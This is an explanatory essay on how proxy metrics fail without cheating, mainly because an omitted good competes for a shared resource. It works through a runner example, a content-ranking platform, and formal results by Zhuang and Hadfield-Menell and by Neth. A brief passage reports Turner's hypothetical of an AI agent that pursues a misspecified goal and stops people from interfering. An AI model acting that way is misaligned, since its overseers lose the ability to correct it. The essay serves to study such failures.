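# How proxy metrics fail without an adversary: competing goods and unwatched quantities

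## What does it mean for a measure to fail without an adversary?

A proxy metric is a simple measure that people pursue in place of something they value but cannot easily measure. Pursuing it can lead them away from what they value even when nobody cheats. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the natural state is goodhart* gives an everyday example. The writer was helping a mentor think through a problem, and the mentor said aloud which remarks she found helpful. This interrupted the conversation too much, so she began to snap her fingers instead. The writer noticed almost at once that their thinking had shifted towards earning snaps and away from solving the problem, understanding it better and saying true things.

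The mentor and the writer wanted the same outcome, and neither was trying to distort the conversation or fool the other. The snaps were a fair signal at first, since they marked comments that really had helped. The writer caught the drift early and reports no harm, so the anecdote is evidence only that a measure can sway a well-meaning person.

The true goal, written U in formulas, is what people value in a situation, here a good solution to the mentor's problem. The proxy, written V, is the simpler measure they pursue instead, here the number of snaps. Optimising a proxy means choosing the available options that make it larger. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model this with a decision-maker who knows too little about the goal to act on it directly. The decision-maker sets a threshold and accepts only states of the world in which the proxy reaches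 it. A higher threshold means harder optimisation. A cooperative setting is one in which nobody wants to defeat the measure or harm the true goal, though people may still respond to the measure, as the writer did.

Writing the true goal as a letter makes it look easier to observe than it often is. A commenter named Gordon made this point on *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published on the forum LessWrong by February 2020. Gordon took his own sense of beauty as the true goal. Anyone who built a formula to predict it could check the formula only by asking him about a finite number of things, and his answers would also be imperfect measurements of his sense of beauty. A fall in the true goal may therefore not show up in any figure that people collect.

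### Goodhart's law in two wordings

The failure of proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He had in mind the relation of the money supply to prices and economic activity. As the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* explains, this relation had seemed fairly stable, but it broke down when policymakers targeted the money supply to try to influence the other two.

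Most people now know a shorter version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) uses this wording, as do most recent papers on the law. The short version is easier to remember but, taken literally, false. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. Goodhart was writing more narrowly about policy that relies on an observable quantity to steer the hidden state of a complicated system. A measure can fail in this way only if there is a gap between the proxy and the true goal.

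Neither wording mentions cheating, but the usual examples nearly always involve it. A university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, and some of them split one paper into three. British officials in colonial India offer a reward for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to kill for the reward (Manheim and Garrabrant tell this story but openly doubt whether it happened). Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's law, refers explicitly to the "corruption pressures" on any social indicator that people use for decisions. Anyone who learns the subject from such cases will look for someone gaming the target, but nobody was doing so in the mentor's conversation.

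### Four mechanisms, one of which needs an opponent

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2017 post that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced. The four are:

- Regressional: a choice based on an imperfect proxy selects for the noise in the proxy as well as for the goal. Height helps in basketball, yet the best player in Garrabrant's example stood only 6 feet 3 inches, so a coach who picked by height alone would have missed him.
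- Extremal: optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Wind speed varies with altitude in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude gives wrong answers higher up.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. Someone who relies on past wind readings and builds a great many windmills in one area can alter the wind there enough to make the readings useless.
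- Adversarial: an agent whose goals differ from the decision-maker's brings about the collapse. The cobra breeders are the standard case.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second agent. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, that agent need not be hostile, as long as its goals do not fully match the decision-maker's. One well-meaning person acting alone can produce any of the other three mechanisms.

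*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the classification, arguing that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law. It also argues that the scheme omits several kinds of failure, many of them best described as problems between a principal and the agent who acts on the principal's behalf. Manheim and Garrabrant do not claim to have recovered what Goodhart meant. They note that none of the older terms had a formal definition, so their own categories do not match the original discussions.

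Regressional and extremal failure also differ in how hard they are to handle. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest to beat. Both seem right. An option that scores very high on a noisy proxy will on average turn out worse than its score, whatever anyone does, but someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to predict the shortfall and correct for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and can then fail abruptly as optimisation increases.

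Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case close to the failure that arises from competing goods, which they call an ignored additional cause. In one version, the goal depends on several factors and the metric captures only some of them. They draw the goal from a normal distribution centred on X + Metric, where X is the factor that the decision-maker has overlooked. If X behaves like ordinary measurement error, the result is a worse case of the regressional effect; if its distribution is different, the result is extremal. In this model X varies on its own, and a rise in the metric does not cause it to fall. If X and the metric both took time, and time were short, every extra hour spent on the metric would be an hour not spent on X, and the error in the proxy would grow in a predictable direction as people pursued it.

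### A weak claim and a strong claim

Goodhart's law can refer to a weak claim, that a proxy stops tracking the true goal once people optimise it, or to a much stronger one, that optimising the proxy leaves the true goal less well met than before. Competing goods matter mainly because they can make the stronger claim true even when everyone cooperates.

A proxy can satisfy the weak claim and still be worth pursuing. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple regressional model, a higher threshold on the proxy raises the expected value of the goal, but by less than it raises the proxy. The coach who picks by height does not get the best team, but probably gets a better one than a coach who picks at random. This is a fair reason to sympathise with critics who would rather not call the regressional effect Goodhart's law.

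Armstrong's post puts the strong claim as a comparison between two policies. Let π₀ be some default course of action, such as carrying on as usual, and let π_V be the policy that makes the proxy as large as possible. Writing E(U | π) for the expected value of the true goal under a policy π, the strong claim is

E(U | π_V) < E(U | π₀).

In Armstrong's example of a nail factory, the true goal is the number of real nails and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximises the proxy takes over more and more of the world's metal, and the number of straight pieces rises while the number of real nails collapses.

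He then constructs a mirror image of the case, in which someone's true goal is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, or 2V − U in the original notation. This goal differs from the proxy by exactly as much as the original goal does, but in the opposite direction. Yet maximising the number of metal pieces would serve it extremely well. So a gap between proxy and goal does not by itself imply harm. The strong claim needs some further fact about how the two are connected. Armstrong thinks people take such a fact for granted when they invoke the law, since nobody has goals like the mirror image.

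Formal work on Goodhart's law also distinguishes weak and strong versions, but definitions of "strong" vary. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal, particularly how often very large discrepancies occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the strong regime as one in which further optimisation lowers the expected goal, and adds a catastrophic version in which it falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines the strong case as the goal approaching its minimum.

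These definitions can give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose a true goal starts at 10, rises to 50 as people pursue a proxy, and falls to 40 when they push further. The proxy failed in the sense that the further optimisation did harm. But everyone is still far better off than at the start, and Armstrong's inequality does not hold if the default was to stay at 10. For competing goods, the strong claim requires the true goal to end below 10.

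That makes the starting point matter, though commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about how much. One commenter, whose phrasing of the two levels Armstrong endorsed, held that the strong claim depends on people already doing unusually well for the world they live in. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the initial level mattered much. He imagined a world where only seeing red has value and red things are scarce. An agent built to let people see red could still go badly wrong there, because a slight error in its instructions might lead it to show red to itself instead.

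Turner's case involves an agent with its own goal, which he expected to stop people from interfering. In a cooperative setting, the commenter's argument is stronger, at least for competing goods. The loss there is a reduction in an omitted good, something that contributes to the true goal but that the proxy leaves out. If the omitted good is already at its lowest possible level, pursuing the proxy cannot reduce it further.

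### Where the three conditions come from

Turner had also offered, earlier in the same thread, a simpler account of why proxies do damage: the agent has one goal, people have others, and it gets the power to pursue its own goal by taking power from them. The reply came from a pseudonymous user, Isnasene, whose comment page on the Alignment Forum, *All of Isnasene's Comments + Replies*, lists it. Isnasene did not dispute that this happens, but answered that the same kind of failure can occur with no adversary present, and backed this up with a small numerical example in which the true goal first rises and then ends below its starting value. From the example Isnasene drew three conditions, which in plain words are these:

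1. Two good things draw on the same limited resource.
2. One of them is worth more than the other.
3. The amount of the more valuable one has never changed, so nobody has noticed that they are worse off when it falls or better off when it rises.

The list implies, and the example shows, that the more valuable good is the one missing from the proxy. A good is "worth more" here if spending one more unit of the resource on it would advance the true goal more than spending that unit on the other good. This gain can differ greatly from how much people would say each good matters overall.

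Competition for a resource and the greater worth of the omitted good are facts about the world that make a loss possible. The unchanging history is a fact about what people know, and it explains why sensible people with good intentions would incur the loss and keep going. The mentor's conversation plausibly met the conditions about the world, since attention was limited and thinking about the problem was worth more than collecting snaps. It did not meet the condition about knowledge, because the writer knew what it was like to think about a problem properly and noticed when that stopped.

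In an informal forum comment, Isnasene goes too far in saying that any proxy in this situation "necessarily" fails at some point, since a person who stops early enough never reaches that point. Isnasene then makes the more careful claim that knowing about Goodhart's law does not tell anyone when to stop. Even someone who knew that the proxy left out exactly one good, and knew the general form of the goal and the resource limit, would still need to know how large the resource was, how much of it was already in use, and what the missing good was worth.

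## How does the loss arise when two good things share one resource?

Isnasene's example, posted in the comments on *All I know is Goodhart*, involves two good things, x and y, and leaves open what they are. The arithmetic is easier to follow if they mean something. Let x be the hours a week that someone spends running, and y the hours they spend with friends. An hour with friends does this person twice as much good as an hour of running, so the true goal is

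U = x + 2y.

The runner has always spent 10 hours a week with friends and doesn't know that these hours matter. Running time has varied between 1 and 4 hours and is now 2. The runner tracks it with a watch and tries to increase it, so the proxy is V = x. At the start, U = 2 + 2 × 10 = 22.

Both activities use the same 20 hours of free time each week, so x + y can never exceed 20. The runner is using 12 of those hours. The other 8 are slack, the part of the shared resource not yet in use, and add nothing to U.

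### The path from 22 to 20

At first the extra running takes up only idle hours. Time with friends stays at 10 hours, and each added hour of running raises U by 1. When the runner spends 10 hours on each, U reaches 30, its highest value so far.

No slack remains at that point. One more hour of running means one hour less with friends, so y = 20 − x and

U = x + 2(20 − x) = 40 − x.

Each added hour now gains 1 and loses 2, so x = 10 is the turning point, beyond which raising the proxy lowers the true goal. U falls back to 22 at x = 18. Beyond this break-even point, the runner is worse off than before anyone pursued the proxy. When running fills all 20 hours, U is 20.

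| Stage | x (running) | y (friends) | Hours in use | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Turning point | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Partway down | 14 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Break-even point | 18 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| End | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The count on the watch doesn't show the turning point, because it rises by 1 with each added hour both before and after that point.

The runner would reach the highest possible U, 40, by spending all 20 hours with friends. Pursuing V never moves the runner towards this, because it never adds an hour to y. Even in the early stage, when U rose, running in the 8 idle hours added only 8 to U, while spending them with friends would have added 16. Maximizing V gives the lowest U of any way to fill the 20 hours.

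The example also depends on the assumption that the runner won't cut time with friends while idle hours remain. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that raises a proxy covering only some of the things a person cares about. If the paper assumed only that the proxy rises, there would be no guarantee for the person, since the robot might raise the proxy slightly by destroying a great deal of something else. The paper therefore also assumes efficiency, meaning that omitted goods may fall, but only to raise the proxy.

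Isnasene's runner is efficient in this sense. A less careful runner might cut time with friends from the start, losing those 10 hours evenly over the 18 added hours of running. U would then fall by a ninth of a point with each added hour, never rising, and end at the same 20. The order in which the runner gives things up determines whether U rises for a while, but doesn't affect its final value.

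### Starting without slack

Suppose the week has only 12 free hours instead of 20. The runner is already using all of them, so y = 12 − x and U = 24 − x from the outset. U falls below 22 with the first added hour of running and ends at 12. The turning point and the break-even point are both at the start because every added hour of running lowers U. With unlimited time, the runner would never have to give up time with friends, so U would equal x + 20 and would keep rising with more running.

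The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* argues that real systems usually start with no slack, because people readily agree to changes that improve one thing and harm nothing, and soon make them all. The system is then at what economists call a Pareto optimum, where nobody can get more of one good without accepting less of another. The post's example is a factory that cares about the number, size and strength of its nails but sets a target only for the number. Buying more machines to meet the target is harmless. Shrinking the mould also produces more nails, but they are smaller. A factory that has already made its easy improvements will be left with options like shrinking the mould.

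A reply under the same post objects that a proxy needs some slack to look good in the first place, because only then does more of the measured thing go along with more of what people want. The two observations are compatible if they describe different times. Running looked like a pure benefit because the runner's 1 to 4 hours all fell within the slack, and pursuing the count then used the slack up. The argument about easy improvements does assume that people can recognise an improvement. Someone who has no idea what friends are worth would not see an idle hour as a missed opportunity to spend time with them, but running would soon take that hour anyway.

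*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds the same geometry in a more complicated setting. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn it reward. Each way of behaving can be described by how often the program takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat faces, and total reward is a linear function on it. The runner's options form a simple version, a triangle with corners at no activity, all running and all friends. Pursuing V means moving straight across the triangle toward more running. U increases fastest in a direction about 63 degrees away from that, and because the angle is less than 90 degrees, U rises at first. When the path reaches the slanted edge, it has to turn and follow the edge, and U falls from there.

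Karwowski and colleagues also found that hitting an edge does not always do harm. They trained programs on imperfect rewards in small artificial worlds, producing 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. Because they drew the rewards at random, this figure does not estimate how often measures fail in ordinary life. It also includes cases where the true reward dropped from its peak but still ended higher than it started.

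### Value per unit of resource

So far an hour of one thing has always cost an hour of the other. In general, let a unit of x be worth a and use p units of the resource, and let a unit of y be worth b and use q. The true goal is U = ax + by, and px + qy cannot exceed the supply. Once the slack has gone, one more unit of x needs p units of resource, which means giving up p/q units of y. The true goal therefore changes by

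a − bp/q

for each added unit of x. This is negative exactly when b/q is greater than a/p, that is, when the omitted good yields more value per unit of resource than the measured one.

Isnasene's second condition, that one good is "more desireable" than the other, ignores how much of the resource each good uses. This doesn't matter in the original example, where p and q are both 1, but it can give the wrong answer elsewhere. Suppose the runner counts evenings with friends instead of hours. An evening is worth 3 and takes four hours, while a run is worth 1 and takes one hour. The evening is worth more but yields only 0.75 per hour, compared with 1 for the run, so the runner would gain 0.25 for each hour moved from evenings to runs.

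The reverse can happen with something that seems minor. A phone call to a friend might be worth only 0.5, half as much as a run, but take 15 minutes. Each hour-long run then displaces four calls, worth 2 together, and U falls by 1. Small, quick goods like this seem most likely to be left out of a measure, because nobody would rank one of them above the thing being counted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a good's sensitivity as the rate at which the true goal rises with the good, divided by the rate at which resource use rises with it. This is the good's value per unit of resource, here a/p for one good and b/q for the other. They prove that if a proxy consists of the goods with the highest sensitivities, and the optimisation is efficient, a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves the true goal. In Isnasene's example the sensitivities are fixed at 1 for running and 2 for friends,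 so a proxy built on time with friends could be optimised as far as the resource allows without lowering the true goal. With diminishing returns, the sensitivities would change as the runner ran more and saw friends less, and a proxy that was suitable at first could stop being so.

### Does the proxy have to fail?

We can test Isnasene's claim that the proxy must fail at some point by varying how much an hour with friends is worth. If that worth is w, then U = x + wy. In the earlier example of a week with 20 free hours, once the slack is gone, each added hour of running takes an hour from friends and changes U by 1 − w. U therefore starts to fall if w is greater than 1, so the claim is right in that case, provided the runner keeps adding hours.

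Ending up worse off than at the start requires a larger w, above 1.8. U starts at 2 + 10w and ends at 20 whatever w is, because the pursuit finishes with 20 hours of running and none with friends.

| Worth of an hour with friends (w) | U at the start | U when slack ends | U at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 25 | 20 |
| 1.8 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 32 | 40 | 20 |

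Between 1 and 1.8, the runner goes too far but still ends up better off. The threshold is 1.8 because the runner gains 18 hours of running over the whole pursuit and gives up only 10 hours with friends, since the other 8 hours came from the slack.

The same bookkeeping works for any weights and costs. Let S be the slack at the start, and let D be the amount by which y can fall before it reaches its floor, the lowest level possible. If the pursuit runs to its end, the total change in U is

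S × a/p − D × q × (b/q − a/p).

The first term is the gain from putting all the slack into the measured good. The second is the loss from moving resource out of the omitted good. This move releases D × q units, each worth b/q in the omitted good and a/p in the measured good. In Isnasene's example, the result is 8 × 1 − 10 × 1 = −2.

A change in either term can keep the runner from ending up worse off. Suppose a standing weekly dinner keeps time with friends from falling below 3 hours. D is then 7 instead of 10, and the pursuit ends with 17 hours of running, 3 with friends and U = 23, which is above the start. With a minimum of 2 hours, U would end exactly where it started. More slack also helps; with 30 free hours and no minimum, U would peak at 40 and end at 30. In all these cases U still peaks before the pursuit ends, so the runner would have done better to stop at the peak.

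In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth describes a case in which "the lower bound rescues us." Two goods are equally valuable, and each takes more of the shared resource to increase the more of it there is. For someone who starts with 2 units of each, the true goal has a value of 4, and pursuing only one good raises it to about 4.25. Had they started with 3 units of each, the same pursuit would have lowered the value from 6 to about 4.25. A low starting point and a high lower bound both protect people because they leave less of the omitted good to lose.

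The loss also depends on which of the two goods the proxy leaves out. Neth takes the same true goal as Isnasene, x + 2y, with a limit of 5 on x + y, but makes y the proxy. Maximising y also maximises the true goal, so there is no loss. If the runner's watch counted time with friends instead of running, U would climb from 22 to 38 as time with friends filled the idle hours, then to 40 as it replaced running. The proxy would still leave out running, and running would still drop to zero, but the runner would reach the best state available.

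A proxy that includes both goods can still fail. If the runner pursued x + 0.5y, an hour with friends would still score less than an hour of running, so the highest score would again come from 20 hours of running. To lead to the best state in this linear setting, a proxy only has to rank the two goods correctly by value per unit of resource, even if its weights are crude. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines the general problem of proxies that depend on every good and can still end in disaster.

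### What each condition does

If two goods compete for a resource and the omitted one is worth more per unit of it, U starts to fall when someone keeps raising the proxy after the slack is gone, as long as some of the omitted good is left to give up. If time with friends came out of a separate supply, more running would leave it untouched and U could only rise. Even when both conditions hold, U ends up below its starting value only if the exchange does more harm than using the slack did good.

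This arithmetic doesn't depend on y having been constant in the past. A runner who knew exactly what time with friends was worth, and gave it up for running anyway, would follow the same path from 22 to 30 to 20. But as long as y stayed at 10, U was always equal to V + 20, so the count on the watch tracked the runner's wellbeing perfectly, and nothing suggested that time with friends should be part of the measure.

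The history explains less well why the runner keeps going. Once running begins to displace friends, y is no longer constant and U is falling, so someone who can feel how well their life is going has a chance to notice. In Isnasene's example, the person feels happier than ever at the turning point, and someone who can feel the rise to 30 should also be able to feel the fall. Isnasene accepts this and adds that stopping in time requires access to the true goal, or at least to a better proxy for it. The loss therefore runs its full course only if the runner cannot observe U directly or blames the decline on something else. Blaming something else is easier for a runner who has never seen y change, because time with friends would not be an obvious cause.

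## When does pursuing an incomplete measure end worse than doing nothing?

The runner traded off only two goods, and the value of an hour spent on either never changed. Most goals involve more than two goods, and each addition to a good usually adds less value than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model that covers such cases and proved when pursuing an incomplete proxy leads to ruin. Neth later argued that they had identified the wrong condition. He proposed one closer to Armstrong's inequality, which concerns whether the true goal ends lower than it would have if everyone had left things alone.

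### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers s₁, …, s_L, one for each good that a person cares about. The true goal U rises whenever one of these numbers rises and the others stay the same. A cost function C, which also rises with every good, represents the limit on the shared resource. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0 and each sᵢ is at or above its floor bᵢ. For the runner with 20 free hours, C is x + y − 20 and both floors are zero.

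The person can't list all L goods, so the proxy V depends on only J of them (J < L) and rises with each one. An optimiser then moves the world from the starting state through other feasible states, and V approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. In the paper the optimiser is a robot, but Neth notes that the model fits other cases, such as a school system that cares about education and measures test scores. The optimiser doesn't try to raise or lower U. The model doesn't specify how fast the optimiser moves or which route it takes.

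### Why omitted goods fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles in a final state, every omitted good is at its floor in that state. Suppose the world settled with V as high as possible and one omitted good still above its floor. Lowering that good slightly would leave V unchanged, because V doesn't depend on it, and would free a little of the resource, because every good uses some. The freed resource would allow a small increase in a measured good, which would raise V. This contradicts the assumption that V was already as high as possible.

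This proof models competition for a resource by assuming that C rises with every good. It does not assume that people value the measured goods, so, as Neth points out, it also covers proxies that people choose only because they correlated with something valuable in the past. If people value x alone and pursue y because the two used to rise together, x still ends at its floor as long as both draw on the same resource. Neth offers this as an explanation of why such correlations disappear when people pursue the proxy.

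This alone does not imply harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the omitted goods to their minimum levels may even be the best outcome, as it was when the runner's watch counted time with friends. Harm depends on how much the omitted goods are worth as they decrease.

### A case with diminishing returns

Their main example is a platform that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (d), and U = a + b + c + d. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses as

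a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers measure only revenue (a) and engagement quality (b), so V = a + b. The platform begins with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a curve on which U rises, levels off and then falls. In this example, the four goods start at (2, 2, 6, 6), and none can fall below zero. If revenue and engagement rise together while the other two goods fall together, the goods follow this path.

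| Stage | a and b (each) | c and d (each) | Sum of squares | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack ends | 3.74 | 6 | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Turning point | 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Break-even point | 7 | 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the runner, U began to fall as soon as the slack was gone. Here it keeps rising for a while, and the reason lies in the goods' sensitivities, or values per unit of resource. In symbols, the sensitivity of good i is

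(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

On the platform this comes to 1/(2sᵢ), because a good that is already plentiful takes more attention to increase further. At the start, the sensitivity is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the omitted goods. Moving attention from diversity to revenue therefore gains more than it loses until all four goods reach 5. By the break-even point, the sensitivity is 1/14 for the measured goods and 1/2 for the omitted ones, so each small shift of attention loses seven times as much as it gains.

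The omitted good can meet Isnasene's second condition, that it is worth more, after people have chosen the proxy. With diminishing returns, a good becomes worth more at the margin as it grows scarce. The platform's designers picked the two goods that mattered most at the margin at the time, but their choice still ends in a loss because the omitted goods become worth more as they grow scarce.

The size of the loss depends on how much the proxy leaves out. If V is a plain sum of some of the goods, pursuing it ends with U at 10 when V measures one good, 14.1 when it measures two and 17.3 when it measures three. A platform that started with U at 16 and measured three of the four goods would drive the fourth to zero but still end with a higher U.

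### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a guarantee that holds for every incomplete proxy, using a property called compactness. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is finite in extent and includes its own edge. A disc with its rim is compact, but half of an infinite plane and a disc without its rim are not.

To apply this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a condition on the states that the resource limit allows, leaving aside the floors for now. For every level u, the set of these states in which U is at least u must be compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or bring U below u.

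Their theorem is that this condition holds exactly when the following is true: for any level of U, however terrible, any incomplete proxy and any good it omits, pursuing the proxy to the end takes U to that level or below if the floor of that good is low enough.

In one half of the proof, the set of feasible states where U is at least u is compact, so some state s\* in it has the highest V. If the omitted good has room to fall, the optimiser can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured good, which raises V above its value at s\*. Because no state in the set has a higher V than s\*, U is then below u and stays there as V approaches its maximum. In the other half, the set is not compact for some u, so one can travel through it without end and construct an incomplete proxy that rises along the way while U keeps returning to at least u.

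They also give a simpler test for cases where U and C are sums of separate terms for each good and the marginal cost of every good stays above some positive minimum. The condition then holds if the sensitivity of each good never rises as the good grows and eventually shrinks towards zero. Either falling value or rising cost can produce such a decline.

The runner's case does not meet the compactness condition. If running hours could go below zero without limit, the runner could keep trading them for time with friends forever and U would keep rising. Counting running hours still leads to a loss, so a particular proxy can do harm without compactness. The condition is necessary only for the guarantee about all proxies.

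The platform doesn't quite fit the theorem either, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity from 0 to −1 would use attention instead of freeing it. With V = a + b, U ends at 14.1 however low the floors are. U could fall without limit only if the attention used kept falling as diversity fell.

### Neth's two objections

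Neth's first objection is that the theorem depends on low floors, and real floors may not be low. His illustration is the earlier case of two equally valuable goods, with U = x + y, V = x and the limit

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

where neither good can fall below zero. Each further unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. The condition on compactness holds here.

From (3, 3), U starts at 6 and rises to about 6.58, when x is about 3.58 and the slack runs out. After that, y falls as x rises, and U is back to 6 at (4, 2). From (2, 2), U starts at 4, and the slack lasts until x reaches 4. This pursuit also reaches (4, 2), but here a U of 6 is the peak. Both pursuits then follow the same path and end near (4.25, 0), where U is about 4.25. That is a loss for people who started at (3, 3) and a small gain for those who started at (2, 2).

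The gain depends on how low y can fall. If its floor were about −0.26, the people who started at (2, 2) would end as well off as they began, and any lower floor would leave them worse off. Many goods do stop at zero, however, such as hours with friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list low floors as one of their two key criteria, so Neth has not found an error in their proof. He has shown that we can't use it to determine whether a given pursuit will end in a loss without knowing the floors.

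His second objection is that the condition excludes any true goal with a lower limit. Suppose we replace U = x + y with U = σ(x + y) = 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which rises with x + y but always stays between 0 and 1. The states keep the same ranking, and the pursuit that starts at (3, 3) still ends somewhere worse. But every feasible state now has a U of at least 0, so if we ignore the floors, the set of feasible states that reach this level is unbounded. The set is therefore not compact, even though we have changed only the scale on which we express U.

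Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to characterise unlimited loss, so they had to assume that the true goal has no lower limit. Determining whether people will end up worse off than they are now requires a different condition.

### Balance

Neth offers two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where U is highest, at least one omitted good is above its floor. A completed pursuit leaves all the omitted goods at their floors, so it can't reach the best state when Minimal Balance holds. Neth compares the goods to people bargaining over a fixed sum, with the proxy representing only some of them, and a fair settlement would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

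Minimal Balance can fail when an omitted good uses a lot of resources. In another of Neth's examples, U = x + 2y, the proxy omits x, and the limit is 2^(x + 3) + 2^y ≤ 20. The extra 3 makes x use eight times the resources it otherwise would. The best state has x at zero, where a little more x would add only three-quarters as much utility per unit of resource as a little more y, so omitting x from the proxy does no harm.

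People may still gain a great deal even if they miss the best state. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted good is above its floor at the start and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than the start. Completing the pursuit must then leave people worse off than when they started. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. It might do well to publish more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum.

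In Neth's example, x + y can reach at most 4.25 when y is zero. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), where x + y starts at 6, but fails from (2, 2), where it starts at 4. Actual Balance also holds for the runner, who started at 22 and could reach at most 20 without friends.

The platform example shows that Neth's formal condition, Actual Balance, is stricter than it needs to be. With only diversity at zero, the other three goods could rise to 5.77 each, giving a U of 17.3, which is above the starting value of 16. The same is true with only well-being at zero, so Actual Balance fails. The pursuit still ends below the start, at 14.1, because it takes both omitted goods to zero. It is enough for every state with *all* the omitted goods at their floors to be worse than the start, which is how Neth informally describes the condition.

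Both balance conditions also assume less about the true goal than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states against the starting state, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Neither requires a numerical scale on which, for example, a friendship is worth exactly twice as much as a run.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the pursuit ends with the omitted goods at their floors, accepting the condition just means accepting that such states are worse than the present one. Neth defends this as plausible because things are already at least somewhat well-rounded, usually for some reason, and people who can't measure everything that matters should be wary of radical change. That seems right for a department or a friendship, but it has to be judged case by case. The condition is still useful for identifying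 the question to ask, which is how good life could be with none of the things people aren't measuring.

### How much is lost

Neth defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible value of U minus its value at the end of the pursuit. Actual proxy loss is the value of U at the start minus its value at the end, so a negative loss means U rose.

| Case | Start | Peak on the path | End | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
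|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, 20 free hours | 22 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Platform | 16 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Neth's example from (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| Neth's example from (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |

Ideal loss gives the value of better measurement. The platform would do better to find out the true goal and pursue it directly than to pursue the proxy to the end, as long as the effort lowered U by less than 5.9. The runner's mistake looks minor when judged by actual loss, yet a week spent entirely with friends would have been worth twice as much as the week of running that the pursuit produced.

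A proxy can also do damage when it includes every good. Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every good in the true goal but weigh the goods differently. They prove that if the feasible states are bounded, then for each Pareto-optimal state, including the worst, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In their example, an automated restaurant manager has a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the weighting is lopsided enough, the manager spends the whole budget on meals and satisfaction falls to nothing. On the platform, the worst such states put everything into one good and have a U of 10, which is lower than the U that results from omitting two goods. Cross and colleagues show only that these proxies exist, not how often anyone would choose one.

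### The long run

All of these theorems concern the eventual result of pursuing a proxy, and none of them gives the rate at which that result arrives. Neth acknowledges this worry by quoting Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead," but he answers that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails.

The worked cases suggest that the worry deserves more weight than that. On the platform, V climbs from 4 to 14.1, and U drops below its starting value only after V passes 14, in the last 1.4% of the climb. The runner is better off than at the start for the first 89% of the added hours, and in Neth's example from (3, 3) the figure is 80%. Stopping a little short of the maximum may therefore leave people better off than doing nothing, even where Actual Balance guarantees that the full pursuit would not.

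The later stages are still harmful, because U falls from the turning point onwards. On the platform it falls fastest at the end, dropping by nearly 2 while V gains its last 0.14. Whether a real pursuit gets that far depends on how hard people push and when they notice the decline, and the model includes neither.

### How good does the start have to be?

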